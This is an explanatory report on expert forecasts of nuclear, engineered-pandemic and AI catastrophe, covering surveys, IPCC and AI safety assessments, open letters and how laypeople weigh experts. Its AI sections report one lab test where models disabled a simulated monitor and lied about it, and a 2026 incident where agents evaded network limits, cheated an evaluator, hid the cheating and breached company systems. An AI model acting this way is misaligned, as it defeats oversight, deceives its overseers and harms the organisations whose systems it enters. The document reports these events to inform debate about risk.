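In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 completed it. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) writes that he chose people whose opinions he valued, from both the political left and right, and did not intend the survey as a scientific poll.

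He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". This is a far lower threshold than nuclear war, since one small bomb would meet it. Most respondents (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack. The median estimate was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. Six people put the five-year risk at or near zero, and nine put it at 50% or more. Four were certain that an attack would happen within ten years.

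Those four were wrong, but the median forecast is harder to judge. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of a major biological terrorist attack in the same decade, and a 40% chance that a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would affect a large part of a city. None of the three happened. If the risks were independent and the medians correct, the chance of none of them happening would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the medians were too high.

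Their forecasts of new nuclear powers look worse. The median respondent expected four more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, but only North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, is known to have done so. One of the 85 respondents later called the group's findings "pessimistic" in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

Later writers have also made the survey sound more alarming than it was. Lugar warned that readers could not simply combine the separate risks of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, because they are not independent. He suggested that the total over five years might be "as high as 50%". Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports this upper figure as the experts' estimate.

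Some individual forecasts were higher still. In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. A specialist writing for Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that this was too high, because 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. The specialist would have put the annual risk about ten times lower. At 2% a year, the ten-year risk is 18%, close to Lugar's median.

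### The 2024 nuclear study

The largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), used a much higher threshold. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. Respondents estimated the probability of one by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

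Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The team emailed 514 people and advertised through professional networks, and 110 qualified experts completed the first survey, along with 41 superforecasters. Separately, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | Median | Middle half of answers |
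|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the project's two surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for a typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey. The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. Pessimists pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control. Optimists pointed to the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and to leaders' fear of retaliation, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

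The experts' and superforecasters' probabilities differed fivefold, even though the two groups did not differ significantly in their general views on whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, or whether total disarmament is desirable. People who agree that deterrence is robust if leaders communicate well can still translate that belief into very different probabilities.

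Careful answers were sometimes inconsistent too. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk would change if certain events did or did not happen by 2030. They removed at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted the participant's written reasons or was logically impossible, such as a risk that rises whether or not the event occurs. The removed answers made up less than 5% of all forecasts. AI researchers and climate scientists have made similar mistakes.

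Experts expected the danger to depend heavily on events. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, and a 5% chance of serious fighting between Russia and the United States, which would triple it. They also thought that six policies, including a secure crisis network connecting the leaders of nuclear states, would together halve the risk. A constant yearly rate therefore describes their beliefs poorly, but it allows a rough comparison with earlier surveys.

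| Survey of specialists | Event | Median | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Project for Study of the 21st Century, 2015 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
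| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 10 million people killed by 2045 | 5% | About 0.25% |

The highest yearly figure is 20 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from the events. Lugar's respondents were thinking mostly of a single terrorist bomb, while the tournament's specialists had to imagine some 800 million deaths. (The 2015 result is uncertain, because a table in the 2024 study lists it as 6.8% by 2030, not 5% over 25 years.)

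### What near misses can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record is weak evidence of the exact risk. If the chance had been 1% in every year since then, the world would have had a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. At Lugar's 2.2%, the chance would have been about 16%. The record is strong evidence only against rates of more than about 3.6% a year.

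Researchers study occasions when nuclear war nearly started. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

An analyst can multiply the yearly number of such incidents by the chance that each leads to war. If there had been 20 serious incidents in 81 years, each with a one in 100 chance of starting a war, the risk would be about 0.25% a year, the same as in the 2024 study. But nobody can observe the chance that an incident leads to war. Petrov's decision might show that the world was lucky, or that people in the system were doing their job. A chance of one in 10 would give a risk of 2.5% a year, and one in 10,000 would give 0.0025%. The number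 of incidents is also doubtful, since governments keep many secret and historians disagree about which were dangerous.

The 2024 study asked about two kinds of accident. If a weapon exploded without any order from leaders, about half of the experts would raise their forecast of a catastrophe. Roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, some of them because the shock might push governments to reduce the danger. The median forecast would not change. If a state launched weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack, the median forecast would triple. Experts gave such a launch a 1.3% chance by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 0.1%.

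Forecasters working for Metaculus gave more weight to false alarms. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, they estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would start in 2022 and judged an accident or false alarm to be the most likely way for a conflict to turn nuclear.

### Epidemics that people cause

Forecasters have a record of natural pandemics to debate: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and then Covid-19. They have almost no record of epidemics that people cause. Many researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza outbreak came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. Depending on how someone judges those two cases, people have caused zero, one or two such epidemics since 1945, a yearly rate between zero and about 2.5%.

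*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is a hundredth of the one in the nuclear study and about 1/8,000 of the one for a global catastrophe. The experts also estimated how the risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain abilities.

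| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the study, AI had probably passed another of the thresholds.

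A later survey casts doubt on whether the experts' estimate had risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters about the same year, using a slightly wider definition that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Experts may also find a capability more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives and nothing terrible follows.

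### Can novices use what AI knows?

A high score on a written test does not show that AI can help an untrained person do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks.

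Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times as high. The AI group got slightly further on most intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit. The benefit was much larger on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

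The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected higher success rates in the laboratory trial. Their median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them. Experts had expected AI to reach its test scores later than it did, yet they overestimated its practical effect, much like the forecasters who underestimated AI benchmarks and overestimated some economic indicators.

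After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents said it would rise to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of the others.

Such a result is more plausible now than it was in 2025. Writing for METR (2026), a trial co-author notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate the real-world effect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the 2025 models had given bad advice at important points, making mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. That advice partly explains some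 of the novices' failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, and the trial is therefore weak evidence about what current systems can do.

### Is the disagreement about AI unusual?

Expert estimates of the risk from AI often differ by a factor of ten or more, as do those for nuclear war and epidemics. The table compares the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts from each group of experts.

| Question | Group | Lower quarter | Upper quarter | Ratio |
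|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | Nuclear experts | 1% | 18.5% | 18.5 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | Superforecasters | 0.15% | 2.3% | 15 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.25% | 12% | 48 |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters | 0.005% | 1% | 200 |

The spread of AI estimates falls between the other two. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because two people can differ by a factor of 200 about a rare event but not about one they both consider fairly likely. The outbreak forecasts also cover only one year. If the upper figure of 1% applied every year, the chance of an outbreak by 2100 would be 52%, as in the earlier example, while the lower figure would give less than 0.4%. Parry and colleagues found that the range narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's result and one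 another's forecasts.

Forecasters can also disagree enormously about risks other than AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a larger factor for extinction from pathogens than for extinction from AI.

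Righetti notes that analysts of nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents have reached vastly different conclusions even when using similar models. He broke down the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker into steps and asked 11 reviewers to do the same. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year, but the typical reviewer considered anything from 0.01% to 1% plausible.

Experts disagree about different things depending on the danger. Everyone in the nuclear study knew that the weapons exist and that a few hundred could kill tens of millions of people, so they disagreed about what governments will do. AI experts disagree about that too, but also about whether anyone will build a machine capable of killing everyone, and whether it would have any reason to.

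Specialists might also exaggerate the importance of whatever they study. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking which regional rivalry was most likely to cause a nuclear catastrophe. Experts on the Korean Peninsula gave the rivalry there a median of 28%, compared with 20% from everyone else. Specialists on China and on Russia also gave their own regions higher figures than others did, but those differences could have been due to chance. Experts on India and Pakistan did not rate their region higher. If AI researchers exaggerate to a similar degree, the effect is much too small to explain the wide gap between them and superforecasters.

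The nuclear experts' median of 5% matches the AI Impacts figure, which slightly supports the suspicion that specialists answer 5% for any disaster in their field. But the nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament gave estimates well below 5% when asked about extinction.

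## Official assessments and signed statements

Most of the specialists in these surveys gave their estimates anonymously, but scientists also take public positions by writing official assessments and signing open letters. The main international assessments of climate change and AI give no probability of a global catastrophe, and neither do the best-known letters. These documents therefore can't confirm or refute the 5% median from AI Impacts, but they show which claims large groups of informed people will publicly endorse.

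### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose authors from among them. The IPCC (2024) describes what happens next in a factsheet on its review process:

1. The authors write a first draft based on published research. Any interested expert can register to comment on it.
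2. The authors revise the draft and write a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
3. The authors prepare final versions, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who wrote it. They then accept the full report as a whole.

IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts of a report, and review editors check that they have properly considered the substantive ones. Reviewers sent 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report, which the IPCC completed in 2023. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final reports, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

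The last step gives governments influence over the wording. In a second factsheet, the IPCC (2024) explains that the authors take part to keep any change consistent with the full report. Delegates can still keep out a sentence that the authors would accept. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted one summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. Such omissions matter because the summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated documents and supply material for ministers' speeches, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of these meetings.

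An alarming sentence in an IPCC summary is strong evidence that the scientists could defend it, because governments that would have preferred a milder one agreed to it. But a few governments may have blocked sentences the scientists supported, so an omission is only weak evidence that the scientists had doubts.

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. Confidence reflects the evidence for a statement and how far the scientific literature agrees on it, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. It has five levels, from very low to very high, and none of them corresponds to a percentage. The likelihood terms do:

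| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science uses both the likelihood scale and the confidence scale for the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. It rates the circulation "very likely" to weaken this century, which means a probability of at least 90%. It also gives "medium confidence" to the finding that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. This means that the evidence and the agreement were moderate, not that the chance of collapse is about a half.

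The IPCC's likelihood terms are also too coarse for very rare disasters. Toby Ord gave climate change a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The IPCC's scale would describe both that estimate and a one in a million chance as "exceptionally unlikely". If the IPCC ever assessed the risk of extinction, it would need to give numbers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired a team of more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel.

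The advisers gave technical feedback, but the writers decided what to publish, so no government could delete a line the way Saudi Arabia did with the IPCC summary. The disadvantage is that no government has formally agreed to the findings.

The contributors included people who disagree sharply about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Thomas Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan were all senior advisers. Dietterich refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Narayanan thinks probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, but well-informed critics had a chance to object before publication.

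Bengio and colleagues divide the question of whether people could lose control of AI into three parts. The system would need certain abilities, such as deceiving people, planning over long periods and resisting shutdown. It would also need a tendency to use them against people's intentions, either because someone told it to or because its training gave it the wrong goals. Finally, it would need an opportunity, such as access to the internet or permission to run important systems.

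The evidence in February was mixed. In one laboratory test, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often lost track of long tasks. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of any future risk were uncertain.

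The International AI Safety Report describes the positions experts hold and the assumptions behind their disagreements. For example, some economists expect AI to have modest effects on jobs, while others expect wages and employment to fall a long way. Much of the difference comes from whether each economist thinks AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. The report also describes disagreement about which abilities an AI would need for people to lose control of it. The first edition, in January 2025, gave three opinions about loss of control in the next several years: that it is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

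These passages describe what the experts disagree about but not how many hold each view, while the AI Impacts survey reports the distribution of estimates without the reasons for them.

The evidence gaps they list suggest why Bengio and colleagues give no single probability. Researchers lack detailed accounts of how loss of control would happen, good estimates of how uncertain the development of the relevant abilities is, and enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into something dangerous. Even with better evidence, a group that included both Hinton and Narayanan would have struggled to agree on a number. Bengio's foreword says the group still used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts.

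A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reached a similar position. It scores existing experiments on how well they measure what they are meant to measure. It finds some support for the claim that AI systems can deceive people strategically, but finds the evidence that they understand their own situation highly contested. Overall, it rates the evidence for loss of control as weak. It attributes this to immature testing methods and adds that the rating is "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low". That caution is fair, but weak evidence also gives sceptics little reason to change their minds.

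### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in a preliminary report in July 2026 that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point.

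Bengio warned more strongly that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is a weak claim about probability, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with it.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first shorter paper, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It describes a real incident between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual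 steps.

Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. He and his colleagues had set out nearly the same three conditions in February, when the evidence came mostly from laboratories. The incident makes their reassurance about current systems less convincing. However, people did stop the agents, so the incident does not show that AI can defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

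The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a technical failure of the AI. They blame the company's poor oversight and want governments to rely on established rules of corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes the related complaint that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. These critics disagree with the panel about who is responsible, which is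 a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could blame the breach entirely on careless management and still expect it to cause something much worse.

The two AI assessments are not independent. Bengio leads both, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report as evidence. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between assessments by separate groups of scientists.

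The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a much shorter track record than the IPCC, which published its first assessment in 1990. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot examine, for example, whether AI in weapons systems makes nuclear war more likely.

### What a signature shows

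Open letters contain shorter and bolder claims than official assessments. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Two months later, BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised a letter in reply. Its signatories argued that AI would be a force for good, not an existential threat, if people made the right decisions about it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

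| Letter | Main claim | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
| BCS, July 2023 | AI is not an existential threat | More than 1,300 |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 800 at launch, later over 100,000 |

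Each of these totals includes people who are not AI scientists. Prince Harry signed the 2025 letter, and members of the public could add their names. The Center for AI Safety labels 28 of the first 50 signatories on its list "AI Scientists", but it uses the label loosely, applying it to company chief executives and a director of marketing science at Meta.

A signature is good evidence that a person accepts a claim, and it can be stronger evidence than an anonymous answer because the signatory has to defend the claim to colleagues. The 2023 letter showed that some of the most accomplished people in AI took the risk of extinction seriously, which was one of its purposes. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it wanted everyone to know how many experts shared them.

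A list of signatures cannot show how common an opinion is, because organisers don't publish how many people declined to sign. If 350 people signed, that could be 88% of 400 people asked or less than 2% of 20,000, though in the second case most of the others might never have opened the email. AI Impacts got a low response rate to its survey, but it reported how many researchers it contacted, so readers can work out how much the missing answers might matter.

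Each organiser approached a different group of people, and the BCS signatories included computing professionals who do not do AI research, so the BCS letter does not show that sceptics outnumber worried experts by almost four to one.

The letters also give no probabilities. A 1% chance of everyone dying means about 80 million expected deaths, so someone who puts the risk at 1% has ample reason to call it a global priority, as does someone who puts it at 50%. Signatories of the 2025 letter might think superintelligence will probably be safe but want stronger evidence before it is built.

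Anonymous surveys give some support to the 2023 letter's claim about priorities. In 2023, most of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. AI Impacts did not ask them whether AI risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and some may have wanted research into more ordinary failures. But the result suggests that most AI researchers support a milder version of the claim, which the letter itself could not show.

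Scientists have also signed more detailed warnings. Fortune (2024) reported on a letter whose signatories wrote that loss of control or malicious use of AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and that this could happen at any time. They wanted each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents. The letter is no easier to compare with a survey, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

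### Why the 2023 letter leaves out climate change

Climate change is the most obvious omission from the 2023 letter, which uses "such as" to introduce pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Several people known for their work on climate signed it, including the scientist Alan Robock and the writer and campaigner Bill McKibben. They are unlikely to have meant that climate change is a lesser danger.

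The letter may omit climate change because its subject is extinction, and many climate scientists doubt that warming could kill everyone. The organisers may also have wanted examples that could kill huge numbers of people quickly, or to avoid a subject that divides American politicians. Each extra example would also have given someone another reason not to sign.

The word "alongside" in the letter also doesn't mean "as likely as." Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, but below it as a cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Someone with either view could sign the letter. Journalists are wrong to cite it as proof that experts rank AI above climate change, because it doesn't make that comparison.

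### Warnings from inside the companies

The heads of AI companies give some of the most quoted warnings. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put it at around 20%.

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are good for business. Calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and a large company can afford to comply with strict regulations that might ruin a small one. But warnings can also frighten customers and lead governments to delay products. Axios notes that investors are pressing AI companies to build faster, which gives the companies' leaders a reason to play down the danger.

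People who reject the warnings can have a stake in AI too. Axios quotes Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Someone's interests don't show whether they are right, so it is more useful to look at people who don't share those interests. University researchers earn nothing from an AI company's share price, yet their median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was the same as that of industry researchers. Bengio, a professor, estimated about 20% in 2023, which is within Amodei's range. Commercial motives may affect what chief executives say in public, but they can't explain why so many other people are worried.

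*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will put profits before safety.

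These sources have an advantage over almost everyone in the surveys because they know about systems that outsiders have never used. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so their warnings may go against their financial interests. Part of the story also fits public evidence. The UN panel's account of the Hugging Face incident relied on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR.

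However, two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many employees" is the sources' impression, not a count. The employees were also talking about whether the models are safe to release, and a model could be unsafe because it would help criminals break into banks, so nobody can convert their fear into a probability that a tenth of humanity will die.

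In reply, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Delays cost money, so they are better evidence of sincere concern than a chief executive's statement, but they are weak evidence of how large the company thinks the danger is.

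A confidential survey of all staff at both companies would be more informative, especially if it used the AI Impacts questions and reported how many people declined to answer. It would show whether the people closest to the most advanced systems are more worried than other researchers, and by how much. It could also test a claim by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who wrote, according to Axios, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The comparison includes nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, but Coxon gives no figure for them or for AI.

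## Telling a contested forecast from a fringe belief

Most people who hear an Anthropic researcher call AI uniquely dangerous cannot check the technical argument for this. They can still ask whether the claim is a contested forecast, which informed people attack and defend with reasons, or a fringe belief, held mainly by people who ignore the evidence against it. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed several tests for laypeople, which work well for claims such as "HIV causes AIDS" but less well for probabilities.

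### Two experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no training can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- the opinion of people qualified to judge experts, including the degrees and posts they award
- each expert's interests and biases
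- each expert's track record

A layperson usually can't check the technical parts of an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, but not conclusive evidence, because quick and smooth replies may only show practice at debating. He also considers whether experts' interests bias them, and cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot.

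Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can know today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. Laypeople can therefore confirm astronomers' expertise without understanding their methods. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, and accuracy on short-range questions has so far been little help in identifying whose long-range estimates are better.

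### Why a thousand followers can count as one

Counting the people who agree with a claim can easily overstate the evidence for it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his own opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. In general, if expert X already accepts a claim, Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

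For example, suppose a layperson gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and an expert accepts true claims of this kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. If the expert accepts the claim, the odds rise fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the odds rise fourfold again, to 16:1, or 94%. If someone agrees only by copying the first expert, the probability stays at 80%.

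Most colleagues fall between these extremes. If someone who has heard the first expert's view endorses it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the odds rise only to 6:1, or 86%. This is probably the case for AI safety researchers who have read the same essays and for sceptics who have read the same rebuttals.

### Tests for anyone with a web browser

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted tests that a person with a high-school education could apply using simple web searches. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field in question. A person's testimony deserves much more weight once they regularly publish research on the subject.

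She also tests for honesty and responsibility. Bad signs include faking data, quoting out of context, repeatedly misrepresenting opponents, and taking a claim to the press before showing it to specialists. In one of her examples, someone says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the first person hasn't responded to the evidence.

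Anderson recommends using reviews of published research, surveys of specialists, and statements by scientific academies to find out whether a consensus exists. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is one, and then to accept it despite a handful of dissenters.

This advice is hard to follow on AI. The people ranked as most expert disagree, and it is unclear whether to rank them by their knowledge of machine learning, AI safety or forecasting. A government also cannot fully suspend judgment, because leaving AI companies alone is itself a decision.

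Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use any of these tests reliably. A well-prepared lobbyist may out-argue a real expert. Credentials can also mislead, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigners against mainstream climate science. Independence is not a reliable test either, because all scientists rely on one another's work, and it takes inside knowledge to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy thinks people use such tests mostly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources and applies the same tests will end up further from the truth.

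Levy's objection is strong when a layperson wants to know which expert is right. Recognising a serious dispute is easier, because a layperson can see that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both leading researchers who have given reasons for their views on AI risk without deciding between them. But Levy is right that even this depends on trusting someone's account of who the leading researchers are.

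### How fringe scientists work

In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) tried to distinguish fringe from mainstream science by how people do it rather than by whether they are right. They interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended their conferences. Many fringe physicists sincerely want to do science better, and their papers can look just like mainstream ones. But mainstream physicists accept limits on which questions to ask and what counts as an answer, while fringe physicists give far more weight to individual initiative.

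In 2016, physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Within days, critics posted at least two papers disputing the result on viXra, an alternative to the preprint server arXiv. Most physicists ignore such papers. Collins asked gravitational-wave scientists why they had ignored an earlier one, and their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal. Such judgments are usually sound, but they depend on a feel for the field that outsiders lack.

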